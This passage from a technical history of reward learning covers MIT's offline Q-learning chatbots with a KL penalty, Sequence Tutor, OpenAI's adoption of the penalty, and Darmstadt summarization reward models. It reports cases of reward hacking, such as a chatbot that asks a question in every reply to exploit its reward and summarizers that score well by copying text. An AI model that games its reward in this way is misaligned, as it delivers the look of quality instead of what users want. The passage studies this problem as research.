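In 2019 Natasha Jaques and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab went further than DialogRPT's designers by training a chatbot that writes its own replies, using rewards such as how positive the user's next message sounded. Users responded more warmly to the trained chatbots but rated them lower than the original model. The researchers used a KL penalty to keep the training under control. OpenAI adopted this technique the same year, and it became part of the recipe for training assistants.

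### Rewards computed from a chat log

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, put over 40 chatbots on a website and logged people's conversations with them for several months. The chatbots differed in design and had learned from film dialogue or casual Reddit conversations, so the log held a wider range of outputs than eBay's, where one system had always shown its most likely translation. The MIT log contained 14,232 exchanges, each made up of a user's message and a chatbot's reply. For the follow-up, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) collected 46,061 exchanges and kept 45,179 after removing profanities, one-character messages and invalid input. They trained offline for the same reasons as the Heidelberg group.

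The website had buttons for voting a reply up or down, but people rarely used them, so the researchers computed rewards automatically from the text of every exchange. The table lists each signal's weight in the total reward.

| Signal | Weight, 2019 | Weight, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of the user's message | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| User's sentiment improves during the conversation | 0.14 | |
| User laughs | 0.15 | 0.10 |
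| Number of words the user types | 0.15 | |
| Length of the conversation | 0.12 | |
| Similarity between the user's and the chatbot's messages | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Chatbot asks a question | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Sentiment of the chatbot's own message | | 0.10 |
| Chatbot avoids repeating words | | 0.30 |

To measure sentiment, the MIT researchers used DeepMoji, a network trained on tweets to predict which of 64 emojis goes with a text. They gave each emoji a weight by hand, positive for happy and negative for unhappy, and added up the weighted predictions. They detected laughter by looking for "ha" in the user's message. A chatbot received half a point for a question word such as "where" and another half for a question mark.

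The reward for conversation length gave reply number $n$ in a conversation of $N$ turns a value of $\gamma^{N-n}N$. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, the discount the researchers used elsewhere, the ninth reply in a ten-turn conversation receives 5 points and the first receives 0.02, so most of the credit for a long conversation goes to the replies just before the user left.

In 2020 the researchers chose the signals more carefully, computing 30 candidates and keeping those that were higher for replies with upvotes than for replies with downvotes. Conversation length, the measure that Microsoft had used to develop XiaoIce, failed this test. But the new mix depended less on users, whose sentiment and laughter made up only 20% of the total. Half of the total came from features of the chatbot's own text, which the chatbot can control without pleasing users.

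### Why Q-learning overrates replies it has never seen

A policy gradient normally needs fresh outputs from the model in training. Jaques and colleagues instead used Q-learning, a method known from programs that play Atari games, which can in principle learn from another system's behaviour. It estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for every possible next word $a$ after the conversation so far, $s$. The value is the total reward to expect if the chatbot chooses that word and continues well. For each word in the log, training moves the estimate towards

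$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the conversation with the new word added, and the last term is the value of the best word that could follow. The discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The 2020 paper recommends reinforcement learning as the only way to improve users' feedback over a whole conversation. But with a discount of 0.5 per word, a reward more than ten words away counts for less than a thousandth of its value, so the training took little account of anything beyond the next reply.

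The maximum in the formula causes the overrating. The chatbots had a vocabulary of 20,000 words, and at any point in a conversation the log records what happened after only one of them. The network has to estimate the values of the rest, and some estimates will be too high. If every word is really worth 0.5 and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of the 20,000 estimates will typically be about 0.9. Q-learning uses that number as the value of the best next word when it updates the value of the word before, so the inflation spreads back to earlier words.

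A chatbot that learns from live conversations corrects such mistakes because it tries the overrated word, users react badly, and the estimate falls. With a fixed log, nobody reacts to the word, so the estimate stays high and the chatbot learns to use it. Bahdanau and colleagues had met a similar problem with their translation critic, which also assigned a value to every word in the vocabulary. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) says that more data of the same kind doesn't generally solve the problem. In one of its examples, a simulated running robot trained on a fixed log first improves and then gets much worse as training continues, even with a larger log.

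### The KL penalty and the lowest of five estimates

The first remedy keeps the new model close to the starting model, which had learned to talk by imitating conversations. Jaques and colleagues replaced the reward for each word with

$$\frac{r(s,a)}{c} + \log p(a \mid s) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

where $p$ is the word's probability under the starting model, $\pi$ is its probability under the new one, and $c$ is a constant, which they set to 2. The second term favours words that the starting model considers likely. The third favours variety, because a word earns less the more the new model relies on it. Averaged over the new model's own output, the last two terms equal minus the KL divergence between the two models, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another.

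Suppose the chatbot has written "I'm so", and the starting model gives "happy" a probability of 0.10 as the next word. Users like "happy", so it earns a reward of 1, and all other words earn 0. If the new model raises the probability of "happy" to 0.40, its adjusted reward is $0.50 - 2.30 + 0.92 = -0.89$. The table compares three possible probabilities for "happy", assuming that the probabilities of the other words stay in the same proportions to one another.

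| New probability of "happy" | Adjusted reward for "happy" | Adjusted reward for other words | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (unchanged) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 0.155 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.063 |
| 0.40 | −0.89 | 0.41 | −0.111 |

The average is highest when "happy" has a probability of about 0.155. Without the penalty, the best choice would be to say "happy" every time. In general, if there are no later rewards to consider, the best new probability is proportional to $p\,e^{r/c}$. With the same reward, a word that the starting model gives a probability of one in 100,000 would rise to less than two in 100,000, so the chatbot gains little by using strange words whose value the network has overestimated.

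The penalty also discourages some harmless changes. If four ordinary replies are initially equally likely, always giving the best one incurs a penalty of $\log 4$, or 1.39. The tutorial makes this objection to KL penalties in general, and suggests that preventing a system from choosing actions missing from the data may be enough. In a chatbot, the penalty's pressure towards variety is partly welcome, since people don't want the same reply every time.

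Jaques and colleagues tested the penalty with ordinary Q-learning and with a variant, Ψ-learning. Ψ-learning replaces the maximum over all possible next words with a smooth sum, so one overrated word has less influence.

The second remedy makes the estimates pessimistic. The researchers computed the value of each possible next word five times, each time with a different random set of the network's connections switched off (dropout), and used the lowest result. For a familiar word, the five estimates might be 0.50, 0.52, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.50, so the lowest is 0.49. For an unfamiliar word, they might be 0.9, 0.3, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.1, so the lowest is 0.1. The usual alternative was to train two separate networks and take the lower value. This takes more computation, and two networks that start from the same pretrained model aren't independent.

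### What the raters thought

Ninety workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk chatted with the new chatbots in 2019 and gave 718 ratings. They rated quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy from 1 to 7 each, so totals can range from 5 to 35. The 2020 study had 80 workers and 600 ratings. The table gives the average totals from both studies, with margins of error of one to two points.

| Training | 2019 | 2020 |
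|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.59 | 16.03 |
| Plain Q-learning | 11.91 | 8.70 |
| Q-learning, lowest of five estimates | 11.07 | 9.38 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 10.58 | 10.17 |
| Q-learning with KL penalty | 13.98 | 12.18 |
| Ψ-learning with KL penalty | 14.67 | 11.30 |

The chatbot trained with plain Q-learning exploited its reward by asking a question in every reply and using the maximum length of 30 tokens. One reply began "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting", which has both the question word and the question mark that the reward required. The KL-penalised chatbots wrote more natural sentences and became more polite and cheerful. In both years they scored significantly higher than the chatbots without the penalty.

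The pessimistic estimates had little effect by themselves, lowering the total slightly in 2019 and raising it slightly in 2020. Batch-constrained Q-learning, a rival method, samples possible next words from the starting model and picks the one with the highest estimated value. Its estimates had drifted so far from realistic language that it often picked poor words, and raters judged its output diverse but not fluent.

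Raters judged the trained chatbots clearly worse than the starting model, but the 2019 paper leaves out the starting model's score. A footnote there reports that the trained chatbots drew better reactions from users but did not get better quality ratings, which sounds like a tie. An appendix to the 2020 paper repeats the 2019 ratings and adds the starting model's score, which is almost 4 points above the best trained chatbot's, with margins of error that don't overlap.

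In 2020 the researchers used a simpler starting model, three times as many exchanges and a new mix of rewards, but the best trained chatbot again scored almost 4 points below the starting model. The researchers had chosen the reward weights and when to stop training by chatting with the chatbots themselves, which should have favoured the trained ones. Users again reacted more warmly to the two penalised chatbots, which scored 0.10 and 0.25 on a standardised scale that combines the signals in users' messages, compared with −0.04 for the starting model, but the starting model got more upvotes.

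The largest gap was in diversity, where the starting model scored 4.05 and the best trained chatbot 2.65. Jaques and colleagues suspected that the chatbots had learned from the small log to stick to the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards. Their measurements support this, since the trained chatbots repeated themselves more, even those with the KL penalty, whose variety term was meant to prevent repetition. The researchers don't report whether a stronger penalty would have helped.

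The learning algorithm seems to have worked. In two standard simulations, one of them balancing a pole on a cart, the combined method did better than plain Q-learning and than imitating the logged behaviour. A program can measure exactly whether the pole is upright, but nobody had a formula for how good a conversation is.

An example from the 2020 paper suggests why users could react warmly to a poor chatbot. A user asked what was up, and the chatbot wished the user a great day and "the best". The user thanked it and called this very sweet. The user's response scores well on sentiment, but the chatbot had ignored the question, and users may just have been returning its politeness. Of the eight chatbots trained on a single signal in 2020, the one rewarded only for sounding positive itself drew the warmest reactions and got the lowest rating, which fits this explanation.

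### Sentiment compared with votes

Because the log was fixed, the researchers could compute each signal afterwards and train a separate chatbot on it. All the chatbots in the next table used the KL penalty, Ψ-learning and the pessimistic estimates.

| Only reward | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| User's sentiment | 15.40 | 14.40 |
| User's votes | 13.00 | 14.53 |
| User's laughter | 12.98 | 14.28 |
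| Chatbot's questions | 14.71 | 14.05 |
| Words typed by the user | 13.70 | |
| User's sentiment improves | 13.60 | |
| Length of the conversation | 13.57 | |
| Similar meaning | 12.43 | 12.85 |
| Shared words | | 14.60 |
| Chatbot avoids repetition | | 15.48 |
| Chatbot's own sentiment | | 12.05 |

In 2019 the chatbot trained on users' sentiment got the highest rating, and the one trained on their votes came sixth of eight. Jaques and colleagues concluded that signals in what people write are a more scalable source of feedback than buttons, because every message has a sentiment and few people vote. The 2020 results weaken that conclusion, since the vote-trained chatbot scored slightly higher than the sentiment-trained one. The differences in both years are within the margins of error. In the caption of the 2020 table, the researchers still report that implicit signals outperformed votes.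 Two of those signals did, but they measured shared words and repetition, not users' moods. The evidence that implicit feedback works better than explicit feedback is weaker than the researchers suggest, as it is for eBay's search clicks.

No chatbot in the table scored higher than its starting model. The one trained to avoid repetition came closest, scoring 15.48 against the starting model's 16.03. Its reward addressed a fault of the training itself and didn't depend on the user.

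The penalty made a large difference when chatbots were rewarded for asking questions. A chatbot rewarded only for this scored 14.71 in 2019 and was the most fluent of the eight. Plain Q-learning, without the penalty, had produced nonsense when the same signal was just one part of the total reward.

Neither study includes a control chatbot trained on randomly reassigned rewards, but the signals did have specific effects. For example, the chatbot trained to sound positive sounded more positive than its starting model when it talked to new people.

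OpenAI compared sentiment scores with human judgments more directly in 2019. Ziegler and colleagues trained one model to continue stories in a positive tone, using a classifier trained on Amazon reviews as the reward. They trained another on 5,000 human choices among continuations. Human judges preferred the second model's text in 77% of cases, so the automatic sentiment score was a poor substitute for asking people which text they preferred. Unlike the MIT work, the experiment used a classifier to score the model's own text instead of a user's reaction to it. The judges also had the same instructions as the people whose choices trained the second model.

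A later paper, *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), found that some implicit signals from users improved a deployed chatbot over its baseline. However, training on conversation length tended to produce more controversial and unfriendly messages, while training on users' sentiment or reactions tended to produce fewer.

### From melodies to OpenAI

Jaques had first used the KL penalty for music, where the model chose among 38 actions instead of 20,000 words. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) started with a network trained on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody. When this network composed on its own, 63% of its notes belonged to a passage that repeated one note excessively. The researchers wrote a reward based on rules from a composition textbook, such as staying in key and repeating short motifs. Training used no human feedback.

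Reinforcement learning on the rules alone erased what the network had learned from real songs. The original network assigned the new melodies about the same probability as notes picked at random. The researchers therefore kept a fixed copy of the original network and used the formula they later applied to the chatbots. Excessive repetition almost disappeared, and listeners on Mechanical Turk significantly preferred the resulting melodies to the original network's.

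They also tried the method on formulas for drug-like molecules. A model learned to earn a high reward by repeatedly writing the one-letter formula "N" or a long string of carbon atoms, so they added rules against both. The share of valid formulas rose from 30% to 36%, but the molecules became simpler and scored lower on one measure of how much they resemble drugs.

The idea of maximizing a reward while penalizing departures from a default behaviour came from control theory, where Todorov, Kappen, Rawlik and others had developed it between 2007 and 2012. *Sequence Tutor* was the first to use these methods to improve a pretrained neural network. It used the penalty to preserve what the network had learned from songs, because hand-written rules only partly describe good music. In 2019 the penalty also served to keep Q-learning away from words whose value it could not estimate.

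OpenAI's first paper on training language models with human preferences appeared in September 2019, about two months after the MIT paper. In it, Ziegler and colleagues wrote: "Following Jaques et al. (2017; 2019), we use a KL constraint". (The 2017 paper is *Sequence Tutor*, in its conference version.) Their modified reward was

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

where $\rho$ is the starting model. Multiplying the MIT formula by $c$ gives the same expression, with $c$ in the place of $\beta$.

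Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point. The penalty encourages varied output, and it keeps the model within the range of text where the reward model's scores are valid. In their story task it was also part of the goal, because they asked people to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. They found that letting the model move further earned a higher reward but made the text less natural.

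They could also adjust $\beta$ automatically during training to reach a chosen KL divergence, which was 10 nats (natural-log units) for the positive stories. Each continuation had 24 tokens, so a typical token in the new model's text was about 1.5 times as probable under that model as under the starting model.

OpenAI adopted the penalty from the MIT method but replaced Q-learning on logged conversations with PPO and a reward model. The reward model can misjudge unfamiliar text, much as Q-learning misjudges unseen words. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues kept the penalty when training models to summarize, and credited the 2019 MIT paper.

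Some later papers credit other sources. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), for example, cites Fox and colleagues (2015) and Geist and colleagues (2019). *Sequence Tutor* had adapted Fox's method, G-learning, among others, so both lines of credit lead back to it.

*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) describes the reason for the penalty as still "not widely understood" and explains training with the penalty as a form of Bayesian inference. The starting model is the prior for what text is plausible, and the reward acts as evidence about which text people want. In the "happy" example, the prior probability of 0.10 becomes a posterior of 0.155. Without a penalty, the objective would let the model put all its probability on the highest-scoring output.

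*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) also combines Q-learning with the KL penalty, this time to train a large language model with a billion parameters against a reward model. It compares the results with PPO's on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues.

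## Summaries trained on human ratings without reference texts, 2018 and 2019

Reference summaries are expensive. By one count, evaluating the entries to the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), a series of summarization contests, took 3,000 hours of human work. No single reference summary suits every reader, either. Someone new to the Kennedy assassination needs to learn that Lee Harvey Oswald shot the president, but a specialist already knows that.

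Yang Gao, Christian Meyer and Iryna Gurevych at the Technical University of Darmstadt trained summarizers on readers' judgments. Their 2018 system learned one reader's preferences for summaries of one set of articles. In 2019 the group used crowd workers' ratings to train a reward model for news summaries in general. Summarizers trained with that model received higher human ratings than rival systems but lower ROUGE scores.

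### Ten comparisons for one summary

Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2018), in *APRIL*, used DUC topics, each a set of about ten news articles. Their system builds a summary of up to 100 words by choosing whole sentences from the articles. They started from the Heidelberg group's pairwise method, which had needed more than 100,000 comparisons, and argued that it wastes most of them. That method tends to pair a good candidate with a bad one, so it soon separates good from bad but takes many rounds to find the best. It also uses each answer for only one small update.

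APRIL splits the work into two phases:

1. The system draws 10,000 random summaries of the topic. It shows the user two of those it is least certain about, asks which is better, and updates a ranker with the Bradley-Terry formula. It does this 10 or 100 times.
2. A summarizer practises on that topic alone, for 5,000 rounds of reinforcement learning. Its reward for a summary $y$ is the share of all candidates $Y$ that the ranker places below it:

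$$r(y) = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y' \in Y} \mathbb{1}[\,y \succ y'\,]$$

In APRIL, the user compares summaries only in the first phase, which trains a ranker. The ranker then scores summaries during reinforcement learning, so ten comparisons can guide thousands of training rounds. The reward model used in training AI assistants has the same benefit, but APRIL's ranker works for only one topic.

Ten answers are too few to set the ranker's 200 weights, so the researchers combined its scores with those from a hand-written 2012 formula that favours summaries covering much of the articles without repetition. With ten answers, the formula made up 70% of the combined score. Without the formula, a ranker trained on ten answers ranked the summaries no better than the formula alone.

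The users in these experiments were programs that scored two summaries by their ROUGE overlap with human-written references and preferred the one with the higher score. A "perfect" user never made a mistake, while others made mistakes more often the closer the two scores were. The table gives ROUGE-1, the share of the references' words that the summary contains, on the 50 topics from 2004.

| Simulated user | Heidelberg method, 10 answers | Heidelberg method, 100 answers | APRIL, 10 answers | APRIL, 100 answers |
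|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 37.8 | 39.2 | 41.0 | 41.5 |
| Sometimes errs on close pairs | 37.5 | 38.7 | 39.8 | 40.7 |
| Often errs on close pairs | 37.3 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 39.1 |

The formula alone reached 37.2, and a summarizer trained directly on the reference-based scores reached 48.4. Ten answers from a perfect user therefore closed about a third of the gap between these scores, and ten from the most error-prone user closed about a seventh. In every row, APRIL scored higher with ten answers than the Heidelberg method did with a hundred.

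Seven people then read summaries of three topics, and all seven preferred APRIL's to the Heidelberg method's every time. Both systems had learned from ten answers by the perfect simulated user, whose preferences were based on the reference summaries. The comparison shows that APRIL learns more from each answer, but it doesn't show that APRIL can learn from an ordinary reader's answers.

### Real readers and their errors

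In *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation*, Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2019) first timed twelve people giving two kinds of feedback. Choosing between two summaries took 43 seconds on average, while marking the important word pairs in one summary, the method of an earlier interactive system, took 102 seconds. Participants also found choosing easier, rating its usability 3.8 out of 5, against 2.4 for marking.

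People agreed with the ROUGE-based score more often when the two summaries were further apart. On a scale from 0 to 10, with $U$ for the score, their choices fitted

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(U(y_1)-U(y_2))/2.14}}$$

so a gap of 1 point gives 61% agreement and a gap of 5 gives 91%. Converted to the scale of the 2018 experiments, the 2.14 becomes 0.64, which lies between the settings for the two error-prone users in the table (0.3 and 1). Those two rows are therefore the realistic ones.

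The formula counts every disagreement between a reader and ROUGE as the reader's mistake. The Darmstadt group's next study found that ROUGE scores for individual summaries correlate only weakly with people's judgments of them, so some of these disagreements were probably due to flaws in ROUGE.

Seven people then made ten comparisons on each of three topics. Afterwards they chose between a summary from the system that had learned from their answers and one based on the hand-written formula alone. They picked the first in 15 of 21 cases. Coin flips would do at least as well about 4% of the time, so the evidence is encouraging but limited.

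At 43 seconds each, ten comparisons take about seven minutes and produce one 100-word summary, and the process starts over for each new topic. That is too slow for a news site with thousands of articles. In *Reward Learning for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Extractive Document Summarisation*, Gao, Meyer and colleagues (2019) instead learned one reward function from many topics and used it to train a summarizer for each new topic. They proved that if the learned ranking misplaces each summary by at most $\epsilon$ places, and the reinforcement learning falls at most $\delta$ places short of the best summary, the result falls at most $\epsilon + \delta$ places short on average. Training took about a hundredth of the time that the best existing systems needed, with similar ROUGE scores. However, the reward function was learned from ROUGE, not from human judgments.

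### What the crowd workers judged

The same group then replaced ROUGE with human ratings. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) used existing ratings from *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* by Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018). Chaganty and colleagues had paid workers on Mechanical Turk about 15 cents per summary. The collection covers 500 news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, each with four summaries by neural systems and one by a person. Böhm and colleagues write that five workers rated each of the 2,500 summaries on a three-point scale, recorded as −1, 0 or 1.

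Chaganty and colleagues wanted to measure language quality and left the choice of content for later. Workers saw the summary but not the article. They rated the summary's fluency, freedom from repetition and overall quality, and corrected any faults they found. A fluent summary that misreported the article could still get top ratings, so the ratings gave the reward model almost no direct evidence about accuracy. Fernandes and colleagues list the study under multi-aspect feedback because workers rated several qualities, but the reward model was trained only on the overall rating.

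The ratings were also noisy. Workers' ratings of the same summary varied as much as average quality varied between summaries. Averaging reduces this noise, but it is unclear how many ratings each average contains. Chaganty and colleagues mention two or three workers per item, and their total of 10,000 judgments, which also covers a question-answering task, is too small for each of 2,500 summaries to have five ratings. With two to five ratings per summary, even a perfect predictor of underlying quality would correlate with the averages at only about 0.8 to 0.9.

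### A reward model built on BERT

Böhm and colleagues first checked how well existing metrics agree with these ratings. ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, had a rank correlation of 0.27 with the ratings. The team also defined a summary as "good" if its average rating was at least 0.5 and it was among the best two of the five for its article. Of the summaries that ROUGE-L identified as good, 39% met this definition. Barring ties, at most two in five summaries can meet it, so choosing at random could do about as well.

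Their own model used BERT, Google's pretrained network, to turn the article and the summary each into a list of numbers. A small network with one hidden layer read both lists and returned a score. The researchers trained only the small network on the ratings because they thought 2,500 summaries were too few to adjust BERT. They tried both fitting methods that the Heidelberg group had used for translations, squared error and the Bradley-Terry formula. The table shows results on summaries held out from training.

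| Scorer | Reads the reference? | Rank correlation with ratings | Share of its "good" picks that were good |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | yes | 0.27 | 39% |
| Sentence vectors (InferSent) | yes | 0.33 | 42% |
| Hand-made features | no | 0.18 | 27% |
| Reward model without BERT | no | 0.32 | 48% |
| Reward model with BERT, squared error | no | 0.49 | 54% |
| Reward model with BERT, pairs | no | 0.51 | 56% |

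Most of the improvement came from BERT's pretraining. Fitted to the same ratings by the same pairwise method, a network that used only pretrained word vectors had a rank correlation of 0.32, slightly below the sentence-vector metric's 0.33, and one that used BERT had 0.51.

Training on pairs did slightly better here than training with squared error, the reverse of the Heidelberg result for translations. But no one had directly compared two summaries. The researchers made ten pairs per article from the average ratings of its five summaries, so the small gain reflects the fitting method and doesn't show that people find choosing easier than rating.

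### A good metric and a good reward

Böhm and colleagues presented their model as a reward, not as a new evaluation metric. In their view, a metric has to rank summaries correctly at every level of quality and for different kinds of text, while a reward mainly has to separate the best summaries from the mediocre and bad ones, and may be specific to one task.

A scorer that agrees better with the true ranking overall can still train a system to write worse summaries. Suppose the true order of five summaries, from best to worst, is A, B, C, D, E. Scorer X ranks them B, C, A, D, E, and scorer Y ranks them A, B, E, D, C. X has the higher rank correlation with the true order, 0.7 against 0.6. But a system trained to maximise X's score learns to produce B, while one trained on Y learns to produce A. Y's mistakes at the bottom of the ranking don't affect the result, because training moves the system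 away from those summaries.

The argument is sound for a fixed set of candidates, but reinforcement learning also generates texts that nobody has rated. A summarizer trained this way can learn to produce texts that its reward overrates, the same risk as with DialogRPT's scores. In this respect, a reward has to be more dependable than a metric.

In *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) demonstrated the problem by searching for outputs that maximise reference-free metrics. One translation metric, Prism-src, scores a translation by the probability a translation model assigns it. For a German sentence about a man with a bad hangover, the search found a translation in which he has a powerful cat, since "Kater" can mean either. It scored −0.4, higher than the −1.6 for the correct human translation. On one of two datasets, the summaries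 that the search found for QuestEval, a summarization metric, were among the worst by ROUGE-2. Deutsch and colleagues had no human ratings of these outputs and judged them by metrics that use references, a kind of metric that Böhm and colleagues distrust for single summaries.

### Two tests with human readers

Böhm and colleagues trained two kinds of summarizer with their reward model. One, NeuralTD, which the group had developed for APRIL, extracts whole sentences from the article. A network estimates how promising each draft summary is, and the system adds sentences that lead to promising drafts. It gets its reward when the summary is complete and trains from scratch for each article.

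Chen and Bansal built ExtAbsRL to pick sentences with one network and rewrite them with another, and they trained the picking network on ROUGE. Böhm and colleagues instead rewarded each pick by how much it raised their model's score. They left the rewriting network unchanged, so the ratings affected which sentences the system chose but not how it phrased them.

People then rated summaries from 1 to 3 in two tests. Both covered how informative and concise a summary was, and the test of rewritten summaries also covered grammar and whether the summary was true to the article.

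| Test | System | Reward in training | ROUGE-1 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted summaries (30 articles, five raters) | NeuralTD | Learned from ratings | 39.6 | 2.52 |
| | Refresh | ROUGE | 40.0 | 2.27 |
| | ExtAbsRL without rewriting | ROUGE | 41.5 | 1.66 |
| Rewritten summaries (20 articles, three raters) | ExtAbsRL | Learned from ratings | 39.2 | 2.20 |
| | ExtAbsRL | ROUGE | 40.9 | 1.75 |

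In both tests, the order by human rating is the reverse of the order by ROUGE-1, and the learned reward's lead is statistically significant.

The second test is smaller but gives better evidence for the reward model. The three extractive systems in the first test differ in their networks and training methods as well as their rewards, and none was a version of NeuralTD trained on ROUGE, so NeuralTD might have won for other reasons. The two rewritten versions in the second test come from the same system and differ in the reward and in a rule about when to stop. Readers rated the version with the learned reward higher on 75% of the articles and the ROUGE version higher on 15%.

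Some of that gain came from less repetition, one of the qualities the crowd workers had rated. Six of the 20 summaries contained redundant sentences with ROUGE as the reward, and two did with the learned reward. Readers in the first test gave repetitive summaries 1.2 on average, roughly half a point below the other summaries from the same system. If the penalty was similar in the second test, having four fewer repetitive summaries would account for about 0.1 of the 0.45-point gain, so readers must have seen other improvements too.

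The summaries still contained factual errors. One article reported that the boxer Mayweather had been almost two hours late for a workout and that his opponent Pacquiao had promised to be on time, but the summary said Mayweather had made the promise. The rewriting network had received no human feedback, and the crowd workers who rated the training summaries had no article to check them against.

### How far the systems did without references

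The paper's subtitle, "learning to summarise without references", describes how the reward model scores a summary, since the model reads only the article and the summary. But 500 of the 2,500 rated texts used to train it were human-written references.

NeuralTD also trained without references, but the researchers added 0.5 to its reward for each of the article's first three sentences that it used. They chose this number by trying values from 0.1 to 0.9 and reading the results. It is hard to tell how much a bonus of up to 1.5 affected the outcome, because the reward model learned from pairs and its scores have no fixed scale. News articles put their main points first, so their opening sentences make a good summary on their own. Some of NeuralTD's lead may therefore come from the bonus, but the study has no human ratings for NeuralTD without it, or for a summary made of the first three sentences,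 to check this.

ExtAbsRL depended on references more directly. Its rewriting network had been trained on them in the usual way. It also stopped adding sentences once its summary reached 1.2 times the length of the reference, because the original system's summaries were about that long. This kept the comparison between the two rewards fair, but it required a reference for every article. The reference's length also gave the system some indication of how much content the article had. A fixed word limit would have avoided both problems, but the researchers did not report trying one.

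Böhm and colleagues compare their 2,500 summaries with the 287,000 pairs of articles and references that the best competing systems needed. The comparison is fair for the extractive system, if one keeps in mind the bonus and the large amount of text Google used to train BERT, but not for the abstractive system.

### SUPERT: a reward without human ratings

Yang Gao and new coauthors dropped the ratings as well in *SUPERT* (Gao, Zhao and Eger, 2020). The method uses the first 10 or 15 sentences of each source article in place of a reference. It represents every word in both texts with Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT tuned to compare meanings, and scores the summary by how closely its words match those in the extracted sentences.

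SUPERT was tested on summaries from the Text Analysis Conferences of 2008 and 2009. Each summary covered ten articles, and human judges had scored it by how much important content it included. The table gives the correlation between SUPERT's scores and the judges'.

| Scorer | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model of Böhm and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Comparison of word frequencies (Jensen-Shannon) | 0.38 | 0.39 |
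| SUPERT | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| ROUGE-1 with four human references | 0.75 | 0.81 |

On a different correlation measure, SUPERT beat the best earlier metric that used neither references nor human ratings by 18% to 39%. It remained far behind ROUGE computed with four references.

The reward model from 2019 did not work on these summaries. Gao and colleagues say this is because it was designed for summaries of single articles. The ratings it learned from probably also contributed, because they measured language, while the conference judges had measured content. Chaganty and colleagues had warned that, in their experience, learned metrics generalize poorly to other systems' output.

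More elaborate ways of choosing sentences for the stand-in, such as graphs of sentence similarity, worked no better than taking the sentences at the top. SUPERT therefore relies, like NeuralTD's bonus, on news articles putting their main point first. For texts that don't, the researchers suggest using every sentence.

The researchers also trained NeuralTD on SUPERT's scores. On the 2008 topics, its summaries scored 10.2 on ROUGE-2, compared with 8.7 and 9.0 with two earlier hand-written rewards. An automatic reward like SUPERT can score any number of summaries without human raters, but the researchers left human evaluation of NeuralTD's summaries for future work. ROUGE is more reliable for comparing whole systems than single summaries, though a year earlier it had ranked three systems in the opposite order from human readers.

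Many more metrics that need no reference have appeared since, and *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) surveys them and their uses beyond evaluation. Learned scores have a recurring weakness, which is that they can track something simpler than quality. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) examined two models that predict whether a summary is true to its article. The models' scores correlated with human judgments at 0.36 and 0.38, but with the average length of the passages copied from the article at 0.59 and 0.76. When comparing two systems that mostly write their own sentences and stay accurate, both models ranked the better system higher only 38% of the time, worse than guessing. A summarizer trained on such a score could raise its reward just by copying more.

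In the same study, scores from Microsoft's DialogRPT correlated poorly with human ratings, at between −0.03 and 0.12 on three sets of dialogues. Durmus and colleagues then trained a new summary judge, penalizing it for encoding how much a summary had copied. The judge picked the better of two accurate, non-copying systems 59% of the time.

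## How the cases compare with OpenAI's work

OpenAI's three main papers on training language models with human feedback are Ziegler et al. (2019), Stiennon et al. (2020) and Ouyang et al. (2022). Ziegler et al. covered summarizing news articles and Reddit posts, and continuing stories in a chosen style. The table compares these projects with four from other groups.

| Project | Starting model | Who gave feedback, and how much | Form of feedback | Training method | Measure of success |
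|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eBay titles, 2018 | Translation model trained on 2.7 million sentence pairs | Shoppers: 148,000 ratings, 164,065 search records | One to five stars; queries and clicks | Offline objectives; copying logged titles; minimum risk training | BLEU, TER, query recall |
| Heidelberg students, 2018 | Translation model trained on 5.9 million sentence pairs | 16 students rated 800 translations; 14 others compared 400 pairs | Ratings from 1 to 5; choice between two | Reward model, then policy gradient | BLEU and two other automatic metrics |
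| MIT chatbot, 2019 | Chatbot trained on film dialogue or Reddit | Website visitors: 14,232 exchanges | Sentiment, laughter and other signals in the text | Q-learning on a fixed log, with KL penalty | Ratings by 90 crowd workers |
| Darmstadt summaries, 2019 | Pretrained BERT, in the reward model only | Crowd workers rated 2,500 summaries | Three-point ratings, also turned into pairs | Reward model, then reinforcement learning | Ratings by three to five readers; ROUGE |
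| OpenAI, 2019 | GPT-2, 774 million parameters | Scale AI's labellers: 5,000 choices per style task, 60,000 per summary task | Best of four | Reward model, then PPO with KL penalty | Labellers' choices; ROUGE |
| OpenAI, 2020 | GPT-3-style models, 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters | Contractors: 64,832 comparisons | Better of two | Reference summaries, reward model, PPO with KL penalty | Labellers' choices; ratings from 1 to 7 |
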